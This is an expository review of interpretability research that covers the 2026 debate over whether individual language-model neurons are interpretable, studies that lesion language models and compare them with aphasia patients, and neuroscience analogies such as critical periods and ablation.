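Reading the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, the most natural way to find out what it does, can mislead even when those inputs share an obvious theme. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most activated individual units in BERT, separately for several datasets, including Wikipedia, books and questions from a website. A unit could show a clear theme in one dataset and an unrelated theme in another, and so could combinations of units.

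Suppose a unit's activation is 5 on song titles, 3 on dates and below 1 on everything else. In a collection of history articles with no song titles, the ten inputs that activate it most will all be dates. In a collection of music reviews, they will all be song titles. A researcher using either collection would find a consistent theme but be wrong about the unit. Splitting the collection into halves, one for choosing and one for testing, would not expose the mistake, because both halves leave out the same kinds of text.

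Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the narrowness of common datasets and partly to the geometry of BERT's internal vectors, and recommended testing any interpretation on several datasets. The inputs that activate a unit most strongly are also a tiny sample. Ten sentences out of a million can't show what the unit does at moderate activations, which are much more common.

### The argument over neurons in 2026

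By the early 2020s many researchers had given up on studying individual neurons because a single neuron often responded to several apparently unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, nearly perpendicular to the others. If this was right, researchers would have to train a second model to recover the features before they could study them.

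Cammarata helped establish this view, but in October 2026 he argued that it rested on misread evidence. In 2020 he and Chris Olah had published a circuit from the image model InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons and to be stored there for later layers to recover. He now writes that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published example. According to an account in *Media Monitor* (2026) of MIT Technology Review's reporting, a neuron that had seemed to respond arbitrarily to cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both share.

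Cammarata blames much of the original confusion on InceptionV1's architecture. He retrained the model with improvements that later networks use, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. When he trained smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things.

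He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually extends its response to similar cases. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". The explanation is attractive but flexible, since with hindsight we can find a chain of associations between almost any two phrases. Following a neuron through training helps, because the intermediate steps then have to appear in the right order, but it would be even better to predict the next extension before it appeared.

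In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues ran more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of the model has many small MLPs called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. They named three results that would have counted against neurons as an interpretable basis: that single neurons rarely play an identifiable role, that they respond strongly to too wide a range of inputs for a short description, and that no description predicts when they fire.

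None of these was the general rule. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each pass through the model raised its loss by only 2.9%, so most of the influence comes from strong activations. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were truly polysemantic. The team had AI agents write a description of each neuron examined, which a second model used to predict the neuron's behaviour. The second model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with simulated ones recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating it.

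The accuracy figure is easier to reach than it sounds. A description such as "mentions of Colorado" will easily separate passages about Colorado from random text, but a passage about Utah is a harder test. Even an accurate predictor can also raise many false alarms when strong firing is rare. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the predictor is right 95% of the time both when it does and when it doesn't, there will be about 50 false alarms for every correct one. The simulation is stronger evidence because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the network uses.

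Two posts from Anthropic's fellows program reached a similar view later in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John". An existing automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention the name.

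In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, though it could still add unrelated concepts on different prompts. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changes to many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. This is encouraging for interpreting networks, but it makes it harder to explain a fact by pointing to one neuron.

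The second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether neurons are useful. A neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, so researchers can use the activation to detect something and the vector to steer the model. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the inputs that activated them most strongly, automatic descriptions and their effects on output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods.

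Successful detection shows that a neuron carries information, and successful steering shows that adding its vector can change behaviour. Neither shows that the model normally uses that neuron to produce the behaviour. A trained steering vector can work just as well without being one of the model's own components.

### The replies

*Media Monitor* reports three sceptical reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford said it amounted to little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda thought the work was interesting but did not significantly change the overall picture. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings is understood. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, since a neuron can have one describable function while its part in thousands of computations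 remains unknown. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

The most quantitative reply concerns sparsity. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) took the 2.9% rise in loss as a fixed limit and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models has to keep on each token to stay within it. Among the dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, Google's open family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell.

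| Dense family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion weights | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The 92.2% figure also left out an expert in the Qwen model that processes every token. Counting that expert, inneratom-ai calculate that the procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 8%. They also suspect that routers make expert neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends mostly legal text to one expert, that expert's neurons will seem to specialise in law. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as the router did. They have not yet repeated this test on the model that Tigges and colleagues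 studied, where routing depends less on token identity.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises Bolukbasi's problem again and asks which texts the Goodfire results came from. An explanation is most valuable where a model might do something unexpected, so the essay proposes tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, strange tokens that make models misbehave, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The last of these matters for in-context learning in particular, because a neuron's role on ordinary prose may not be its role when the prompt defines a new task.

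*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with the principal components of their activations. It found that the components explained the network more completely and were easier to interpret. If Cammarata is right that better architectures made neurons interpretable, we should expect this result from an early network, and it is weak evidence about current ones.

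Some of the argument is more theoretical than empirical. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, one feature might raise the activation of two neurons while a second feature raises one and lowers the other. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though there are no more features than neurons. Refuting superposition would therefore not be enough to show that individual neurons are interpretable. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLPs. She argues that the stream has much more to compress and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. On that view, superposition might affect the vectors that connect neurons but not the neurons themselves.

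### From a few neurons to the whole network

Cammarata's side first needs a random sample of neurons. Striking examples can't show how common legible neurons are, and the hand-picked heads of 2022 had the same limitation. If researchers drew 100 neurons at random and could describe 90 of them by criteria fixed in advance, they could put the true share at roughly 83–94%. The descriptions would also have to predict activity on unfamiliar kinds of text and distinguish the right inputs from near misses. inneratom-ai plan a labelling study to test the 90% claim.

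Even a reliable 90% would be a result about neurons taken one at a time. To support a claim about the network, researchers could overwrite many neurons at once with the activations predicted from those neurons' descriptions, and see whether the network still works. Small errors in thousands of neurons might cancel out or accumulate, and we can't tell which from the 73% recovered for single neurons. The explanation would also have to hold in other models. Biderman and colleagues note that most circuit studies examine a single model, and often a single checkpoint, so nobody knows whether the same circuit exists after training from a different random seed.

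Sceptics also need more than a few tangled neurons to refute a claim about most neurons, and Tigges and colleagues already concede that such neurons exist. The sceptics would have a stronger case if they found a behaviour that depends on a combination of neurons and can't be predicted from their individual descriptions, or if they showed that the weak activations that looked expendable on average are essential for rare but important inputs.

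Ablation experiments could also show that the unexplained neurons contribute disproportionately to a model's behavior. Cammarata reported that 2–4% of neuron poles were not yet understood. If the same share applied to the neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for each token, between 5,700 and 11,400 of them would have no explanation. To test how much these neurons matter, researchers could ablate them together and compare the damage with that from ablating an equal number of well-understood neurons with similar activations.

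## Comparing damaged language models with people with aphasia

In 2026 several research groups damaged language models and compared the results with clinical tests and brain recordings. Most used data from people with aphasia, a loss of language abilities after a brain injury. According to *Relationship Between Brain Lesions in Patients with Post-Stroke Aphasia and Their Performance*, 21–38% of people who survive a left-hemisphere stroke develop aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and ungrammatically but understand relatively well, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but convey little meaning.

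Lesion–symptom mapping tries to find which parts of the brain an ability depends on. Researchers scan many patients, record where each brain is damaged, and look for places where damage accompanies a particular deficit. *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped* (Mah, Husain and colleagues, 2014) showed that the usual method, which tests one small volume of tissue at a time, puts functions in the wrong place. Strokes tend to damage certain areas together, so an irrelevant area can look as important as the one that matters. *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping* adds that repeating the study only reinforces this error, because the error comes from the shape of the strokes and not from noise. Researchers who damage a language model avoid this problem because they choose which parts to damage.

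### Which damage produces which symptoms

*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that damaged models can reproduce particular types of aphasia. The researchers trained copies of two models on transcripts from people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, identified the units that contributed most to that training, and disabled them in stages. Disabling these units caused a more systematic, aphasia-like decline on a text-only version of a clinical test than disabling the same number of randomly chosen units.

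Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, tested the resemblance more strictly. They used five versions of the Llama, Gemma and OLMo models, each with about a billion weights. Each time, they picked one of the seven weight matrices in one layer (four for attention, three for the MLP) and set 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its weights to zero, choosing the weights at random. The damaged models answered 20 prompts, and another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked every answer for 21 symptoms. This produced 112,426 scored outputs, or 44,527 after the team merged duplicates.

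MLP damage led more often to unclear meaning, stock phrases and drifting off the topic. Attention damage led relatively more often to problems that the test classes as phonological or lack of fluency, such as garbled words and false starts. The differences were small. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of answers after MLP damage and 56.8% after attention damage, and the largest shift towards any symptom was 2.2 percentage points. But the pattern recurred in all three model families, with other random seeds and when the team replaced weights with averages instead of zeros. It also held when the team compared conditions with similar numbers of symptoms, so it probably doesn't just reflect heavier damage from MLP lesions.

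The symptoms also depended on how deep in the network the damage was. Missing word endings, missing function words and oversimplified sentences were most common after damage to the earliest layers. Several problems with meaning also peaked with damage in the first half of the network, while garbled words and false starts peaked with damage about 60% of the way through. Damage to layers more than about 70% of the way through had almost no effect.

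These comparisons are evidence about the models' mechanisms because the team damaged known parts and compared the effects within the same model. The conclusion doesn't depend on the models resembling patients, since the clinical test serves only as a detailed checklist of errors. But the conclusion is coarse, because it covers kinds of component and not the steps they carry out. It may also not extend far beyond small models. In a model with 7 billion weights, damaging a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, perhaps because other components compensated.

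The team then scored 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of recorded speech. A thousand came from people without aphasia and the rest from people with one of five types of aphasia.

| Symptom | AphasiaBank texts | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

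Some of this gap comes from the set-up. Some of the outputs came from undamaged models, which lowers the rates, and the models always chose the most probable next token, which encourages loops. The combinations of symptoms are more informative. In a smaller set of texts scored by speech-language pathologists, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in the human texts, but only three did in the models' texts. Fifty of the 306 human texts fitted the template for a classical syndrome, while none of the 255 model texts did.

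Roll and colleagues conclude that some damage makes a model resemble one type of aphasia more than another, but that the differences far outweigh the resemblance. They attribute human symptom patterns to the way the brain happens to be organised. Blood supply may partly explain these patterns. *Where are aphasia theory and management "headed"?* explains that each classical syndrome is a group of deficits that often occur together because one blood vessel supplies the tissue involved. There is no reason to expect random damage to a weight matrix to produce the same groups, even if the underlying abilities were organised alike in models and people.

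### Searching for a particular type of aphasia

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the symptoms of aphasia and searches for damage that produces them. Each of 11 models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-2-13B and Qwen3.5-9B, had to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, both AphasiaBank tasks. A classifier trained on AphasiaBank's human transcripts sorted the answers into normal speech, three classes of aphasia and "model scrambles" (stray brackets, loops and other failures that people don't produce).

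The search ranked attention heads by how much removing each one alone made the answer look like the target, which was Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia or aphasia in general. It then removed heads cumulatively in that order until the classifier gave the target a probability above 50%, and restored any that were unnecessary. This worked in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target. On a subset of 42 combinations, the search succeeded 38 times, while no method guided by statistics of the patients' transcripts succeeded more than 10 times. With 101 heads removed, Llama-2-13B's story became "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me."

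The label fitted only the answer used in the search. The lesions also impaired language on new prompts, but the Broca and Wernicke lesions produced their intended type in only 1 of 184 answers. A search through many sets of heads for one that pushes a single answer over a threshold will favour lucky matches. The lesions for the two types also shared three times as many heads as expected by chance. So the study found heads that these models need for coherent storytelling, which is evidence about their mechanisms, but it did not find separate "Broca" and "Wernicke" circuits.

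Steering generalised better. The team subtracted a model's average internal vector for healthy speakers' transcripts from its average for patients' transcripts, then added the resulting direction to the intact model's internal vectors as it wrote. On new prompts, at least one of two experts recognised Broca's aphasia in 44 of 76 answers steered towards it and 13 of 77 steered towards Wernicke's. At least one recognised Wernicke's aphasia in 44 of the 77 answers steered towards it and 9 of the 76 steered towards Broca's. This shows that the models can represent the two styles of speech separately. As with other steering results, it doesn't show that intact models normally use those directions.

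The team also tried to repair damaged models by removing the aphasia direction from their internal vectors. After this, 53 of the 54 lesions no longer produced the target type, but 52 of the resulting answers were scrambles. Removing a random direction instead had the same effect on 50 or 51 lesions. Removing the aphasia direction therefore changed the kind of failure without restoring function. Counting only the answers that stopped looking aphasic would have made the repair seem almost completely successful.

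### Using human brains as the yardstick

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, compared damaged models with healthy brains. They used scans of 112 native speakers of English, Chinese or French listening to about 100 minutes of *The Little Prince* in their own language. Six models from the LLaMA2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families processed the same text. For each small volume of the brain, they fitted a linear formula to predict activity from the model's final-layer vectors, then measured the correlation between predicted and actual activity in a held-out part of the recording.

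To decide what to damage, they trained each model further on novels in each language and scored every weight $\theta$:

$$I_L(\theta) = |\theta| \sum_t \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_L}{\partial \theta^{(t)}}\right|$$

A weight scores highly for a language if it is large and the loss on that language was sensitive to it throughout training. The team ranked weights by the sum of their scores for the three languages to find shared weights. They used other rankings to find weights that mattered much more for one language than for the others. They then set the top 1% of weights in one ranking to zero.

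Removing the shared weights cut the correlation with brain activity by 60.32% on average. Intact models consistently predicted brain activity better than damaged ones in each language, and the study used models with random weights removed as a control. However, removing the shared weights nearly destroyed the models. The perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B, which is the exponential of its average loss, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model that gave every token in Qwen's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of about 150,000. It would be surprising if a model this damaged still predicted brain activity well.

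Cui and colleagues say this loss of ability is a confound that their random control doesn't fully resolve. Removing random weights is also a lenient comparison, because the formula tends to select large weights. The team suggests removing different numbers of weights and comparing lesions that harm language modelling equally.

The language-specific lesions are more informative because they left the models largely working. In Mistral-8B, which the team shows in detail, damage to the English weights reduced the fit to English listeners' brain activity most, and the same held for Chinese and French. However, the predictions for English listeners come from the model's processing of English text, so anything that harms its English may reduce the fit. The lesions show which weights the model's representation of each language depends on, which is evidence about its mechanism. The loss of brain fit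 shows that those representations carry information that helps predict brain activity but, as Cui and colleagues say, it doesn't imply that the cortex runs the same algorithm as a transformer.

In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) used data on patients' brain damage to interpret the errors of a damaged language model. For each of 24 brain regions, they fitted a linear formula that uses the proportions of different errors a patient makes to predict how much of the region is damaged. The data came from 214 patients for picture naming and 184 for sentence completion. They then damaged LLaVA 1.6, a model with 13 billion weights, by adding random noise to the weights of one layer at a time. They gave it the same tests and entered its errors into the formulas to predict the brain damage of a patient who made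 the same errors.

They compared each prediction with the average real lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's and, as a control, with the average lesion of five random patients. The prediction matched the similar patients better in 67.1% of 1,987 naming conditions and 68.3% of 2,228 sentence-completion conditions, where chance would give about 50%. The gains in correlation were small, averaging 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentence completion.

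The study provides evidence about whether the model's errors resemble human ones, but not about how the model produces them. The formulas were fitted to these same patients' errors and lesions, so even for an invented error profile they would tend to predict the lesions of patients with similar errors.

The same problem affects the study's most striking finding. Models with many errors of meaning received predicted lesions in the brain's ventral pathway, which links words to meanings, while those with many errors of sound received them in the dorsal pathway, which links words to speech. Fridriksson and colleagues warn that the patients' errors already follow this division, so the pattern may be "inherited from the training data". (Two of the authors have ownership interests in companies that hold patents on the method.)

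### Why similar errors can have different causes

A patient and a damaged model may both call a cat a dog for different reasons. The patient may have trouble choosing between related words, while the model may have a distorted representation of the picture. A model trained on human text also tends to give related words high probabilities, so when damage weakens the right answer, a related word is likely to replace it, however the network is organised.

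A match is even easier to find when researchers try many kinds of damage. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, tried 4,000 combinations of layer, extent and noise in LLaVA, each with 50 random seeds. For 97.8% of 278 patients, they found damage that reproduced at least six of the seven response categories in roughly the same proportions as the patient's responses. The match was about as good when they damaged only units that a localizer had linked to naming, so it doesn't show which units matter.

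In a follow-up, *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to infer from LLaVA's naming errors which layer they had damaged and how badly. It predicted the exact layer only 14.8% of the time, but was within five layers 77.6% of the time. When the team applied the predicted damage to a fresh copy of the model, the copy still closely reproduced the original errors in 81.4% of cases. This rate was about the same whether or not the predicted layer was correct.

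The location of the damage still mattered somewhat. In a further test, choosing the layer at random lowered the success rate from 79.9% to 62.8%, while replacing the inferred severity with an average lowered it to 42.4%. Errors are therefore better evidence of how much damage there is than of where it is. If damage to different layers of one model can produce nearly the same errors, similar errors in a model and a brain are weak evidence that the two are organised in the same way.

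Even in people, the type of aphasia is only a rough guide to where the brain is damaged. *Capturing multidimensionality in stroke aphasia* found large overlaps between the lesions of patients with different types of aphasia. Even an accurate description of a model's output as "Broca-like" therefore wouldn't identify a precise counterpart in the brain.

### Predicting a deficit before causing it

Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, came closest to a stricter test. They compared the model's errors with patients' errors picture by picture, because a model can make each type of error as often as a patient does but on different pictures. The model, LLaVA, chooses words but has no stage that assembles speech sounds. They therefore predicted in advance that, when damaged, it would make errors of meaning on the same pictures as patients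 do, but not errors that depend on sound, such as "mat" for "cat".

They tested this on 175 pictures and 88 patients. Six of the eight response categories tended to occur on the same pictures in patients and model, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.50. The two categories predicted not to match had correlations of 0.11 and 0.08. This is better evidence than a match found by searching, but the prediction was not entirely blind, because the group had already found that LLaVA rarely substitutes similar-sounding words. Distorted words, such as "sheeb" for "sheep", also matched, although they seem to depend on sound. The team had made no firm prediction about these and explained the match afterwards. The prediction was also based on a stage that the model lacks by design, so the result is more informative about human word production than about where anything happens in LLaVA.

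To test for shared organisation, researchers would need to start with a part of the model already located without using patient data. Token-copying heads are a candidate. Without them, Llama-2-7B failed to repeat random tokens but could still translate. This is a little like conduction aphasia, in which people speak fluently and understand well but struggle to repeat what they hear. If patients with conduction aphasia also turned out to have an unexpected difficulty with some kinds of grammar, researchers could predict that removing the heads would cause the same difficulty in the model. They could write down in advance how large the effect should be and which abilities should survive.

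They would then remove the heads and, in separate tests, damage other parts enough to raise the model's overall loss by the same amount. If only the predicted damage caused the grammatical problem, and the result held in other models, a shared organisation would become more plausible. If damage anywhere caused it, the problem would reflect only how hard the task is. The second deficit should also have no obvious connection with the first. Almost any system that can't copy will fail to repeat a telephone number, so correctly predicting that failure would not be evidence that the model and the brain are organised alike.

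## How far the comparison with neuroscience holds

Interpretability researchers borrow methods from neuroscience more often than they compare symptoms between networks and brains. Networks are much easier to experiment on. A researcher can record every activation, damage one copy of a network while keeping another intact, and repeat the training from the same initial weights with the same data in the same order. Neuroscientists can't repeat an animal's development this way, because no two animals start out identical. Brains also recover and rewire after an experiment. They learn by rules that neuroscientists only partly know, while a network's weights follow the gradient of a loss that its developers chose. A newborn brain already carries the results of evolution, whereas a network usually starts from random weights.

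### Development and training

In the early 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one eye closed in newborn kittens for at least a month, then recorded from neurons in the primary visual cortex. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* recounts that over 98% of the neurons no longer responded to the closed eye. *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* gives an early count in which one cell in 84 responded to that eye. The open eye served as a control because it belonged to the same animal.

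Closing an eye in an adult cat had little or no effect. According to *Treatment of amblyopia in the adult*, kittens became susceptible to eye closure quite suddenly near the start of their fourth week and were no longer susceptible after the third month. Neuroscientists call such a window a critical period.

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, simulated a cataract in an image classifier by blurring its training images. For the first part of training, they shrank each photograph from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged it again. They then trained the network on clear images for another 160 epochs (passes through the data), regardless of how long the blur had lasted. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never reached normal accuracy, and its final error was up to three times the normal rate. When they blurred the images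 for only 40 epochs and varied the starting point, the network was most sensitive at around epoch 30, during rapid early learning, and later blurring did little or no harm.

Turning the images upside down or shuffling the labels early in training did no lasting damage. Replacing the images with random noise did less damage than blurring them, although noise contains no information about the photographs. Achille and colleagues explain that blur falsely teaches the network that images have no fine detail. They point out that rearing animals in the dark can similarly lengthen the critical period and make the effects of deprivation less severe. The network's critical period also appeared with a constant learning rate, so the usual smaller steps late in training can't explain it.

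The networks' sensitivity curves are similar in shape to those for kittens, but their timescales can't be compared, because nobody knows how many epochs correspond to a day of a kitten's life.

To explain the timing, the team measured how strongly the network's predictions depended on its weights, using the trace of the Fisher information matrix:

$$\text{tr}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w(y|x)}\left[\lVert \nabla_w \log p_w(y|x) \rVert^2\right]$$

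Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is a label drawn from the network's own predictions, and $w$ stands for the weights. The result is large when small changes to the weights alter the predictions a lot. It rose early in training and then fell, closely following the network's sensitivity to blur. Achille and colleagues compare this rise and fall to the growth and later pruning of connections in a young brain.

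The fall in Fisher information may simply reflect the network becoming more confident. If a network gives a yes-or-no answer with probability $p$, and a single weight sets the log-odds of that answer, the Fisher information is $p(1-p)$, which drops from 0.25 to about 0.01 as $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.99.

The layer-by-layer results are more specific. A network trained normally relied mostly on its middle layers, while one trained on blurred images relied more on its upper layers. The network partly reorganised if the blur ended early, but its middle layers remained underdeveloped if the blur ended late.

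### Whether critical periods share a cause

Hubel and Wiesel thought that competition between the eyes caused the near-total loss of responses to a single closed eye. When they closed both eyes from birth, more than half of the cells still responded to both, so lack of input alone couldn't account for the loss.

A toy model shows how competition can do this. Suppose both eyes send the same signal to a cell that has to reproduce it by multiplying the two inputs by weights $w_L$ and $w_R$ and adding the results. Both weights start at zero, and each grows in proportion to the remaining error, $1 - w_L - w_R$, while its eye is open. The table shows the weights after a long early closure and a long period with both eyes open.

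| Closed early | Final $w_L$ | Final $w_R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither eye | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left eye | 0 | 1 |
| Both eyes | 0.5 | 0.5 |

By the time the left eye opens, input from the right eye is already enough for the task, so there is no error left to correct. Closing both eyes only delays learning.

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports critical periods in networks whose layers only multiply their input by a matrix. These periods depended on the number of layers and the structure of the data, and competition between sources of input affected which features the networks learned.

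The critical periods in kittens and in these networks may therefore share a cause at a very general level, in that early learning can leave little for later input to change. They don't share a mechanism. Neuroscientists attribute the kitten's critical period to biochemical changes that regulate how easily the brain rewires, and these networks have no such regulation. Many different learning rules could also produce the pattern in the table.

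Whether a deficit counts as permanent depends on which remedies researchers try. *Fast Recovery of the Amblyopic Eye Acuity of Kittens* describes kittens whose deprived eye recovered quickly after a brief stay in total darkness. Achille and colleagues gave their networks only further ordinary training.

The term has since moved further from its biological meaning. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) uses it for the early epochs that determine whether various training techniques succeed, and looks for a systematic way to locate them to make training more efficient.

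Biologists' measurement errors are relevant to the study of neural networks whether or not the underlying causes are the same in both. In mice and cats, closing one eye in the first week after the eyes open doesn't shift the balance between the cortex's responses to the two eyes, so researchers concluded that the critical period had not yet begun. *A Critical Look at Critical Periods* calls this conclusion erroneous. Closing the eye opposite the recorded cortex stops responses to the open eye from strengthening normally but leaves the balance roughly unchanged. The standard measure missed this effect, much as prefix-matching scores missed the early growth of the induction circuit in the model that Hoogland and colleagues studied.

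### Injury and ablation

A patient's brain has usually had weeks or months to adjust by the time researchers test it, whereas an ablated network is tested immediately. Its later layers react to the altered input within the same run, as in self-repair, but their weights stay fixed.

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, until each rat had its own precise sequence of movements. When they injected the motor cortex with a drug that temporarily silences neurons, the rats performed much worse. But rats whose motor cortex the researchers had permanently destroyed could still do the task when tested 5 to 10 days later, so the impairment after silencing does not show that the motor cortex carries out the skill.

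According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, the team found this by chance. Bence Ölveczky, who led the research, accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex during an injection and decided to destroy that area completely. Ten days later the rat pressed the lever correctly, without having practised in the meantime.

In zebra finches, a brain area called Nif sends signals to another, HVC, which controls the timing of the song. Silencing Nif with a drug reduced the song to something like a young bird's babble. But birds whose Nif had been permanently destroyed began singing again two days later, and their songs sounded normal.

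The researchers then destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. In the four birds with nearly complete damage, HVC's activity fell at once, and some of the first songs afterwards were badly degraded. By the second day, the song had reliably returned to its old form. The timing pattern of HVC's activity recovered mostly overnight, when the birds weren't singing, so practice probably doesn't explain the recovery.

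Otchy and colleagues suggest that HVC's neurons adjusted to the loss of input from Nif. Suppose a neuron fires when its input reaches 10, and it normally receives 7 from other neurons in HVC and 4 from Nif. Without Nif it gets only 7 and stops firing. If its threshold then gradually falls to 6, it fires again. In a simulation, such adjustments restored the song, though the team couldn't exclude other mechanisms.

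A circuit is permissive if other circuits currently need its activity but get no essential information from it. An instructive circuit supplies information or computation that isn't available elsewhere. Nif and the motor cortex seem to be permissive for performing these two skills. But the motor cortex is necessary for learning the lever task, and Ölveczky calls it a teacher or tutor in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Teacher and performer*. Artificial networks can also need a structure for learning that they no longer need for performance, such as class-selective neurons in image classifiers.

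Ablating a head resembles the drug more than the permanent lesion, especially if zeroing the head removes a constant that later neurons depend on. Researchers could imitate the birds' recovery by zeroing the head and then shifting each later neuron's bias (a constant added to its input) until the neuron's average activity on ordinary text returned to normal. If the behaviour came back without training on the task, the head was probably permissive.

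The permanent lesion isn't always the better test, because recovery can hide a real contribution. *Methods matter* describes two areas of the primate brain that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Permanently losing either one causes only temporary problems, but losing both causes lasting ones. An experimenter who removed one area and tested the animal only after it recovered would wrongly conclude that the area had no part in eye movements.

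Brains also show something like immediate self-repair. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment on hippocampal cells that had been active in a place where animals received cocaine. Inhibiting those cells with light activated other, previously quiet cells. The researchers then used this new activity to change the animals' memory of the place, and the animals lost their preference for it. Such a change can outlast the experiment, whereas an ablated network works exactly as before once researchers restore the missing output.

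### Optogenetics and clamping

Clamping is far more exact than optogenetics, which inspired it, because researchers can be certain that they directly change only what they clamp. Optogenetics uses light to make brain cells more or less active, and the light spreads. *Overcoming off-target optical stimulation-evoked cortical activity in the mouse brain in vivo* found strong off-target effects in the visual cortex of mice when the light came through an optical fibre.

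More precise targeting wouldn't remove the indirect effects. Otchy and colleagues also stimulated the rats' motor cortex with light too weak to make a resting rat move, and a 50-millisecond pulse at the first lever press was enough to disrupt the skill. In *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals*, suppressing one small part of the cortex produced mixed responses in the surrounding network rather than a uniform decline. *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits* warns that any manipulation resets the brain to a new state, which makes it hard to attribute a change in behaviour to the targeted circuit.

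Clamping during training avoids part of this problem because the rest of the network learns under the altered conditions. In that respect, it resembles a permanent lesion more than a brief pulse of light. But the resulting network may differ from the one researchers wanted to explain.

### Recorded units in a chip with a known design

Neuroscientists record from a tiny fraction of the brain's neurons and often hope that more data will solve the problem. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) argues for studying entire brains from the bottom up, because many hidden factors can mislead researchers who record only part of one. Interpretability researchers already have complete recordings, so it matters whether these are enough to understand a network.

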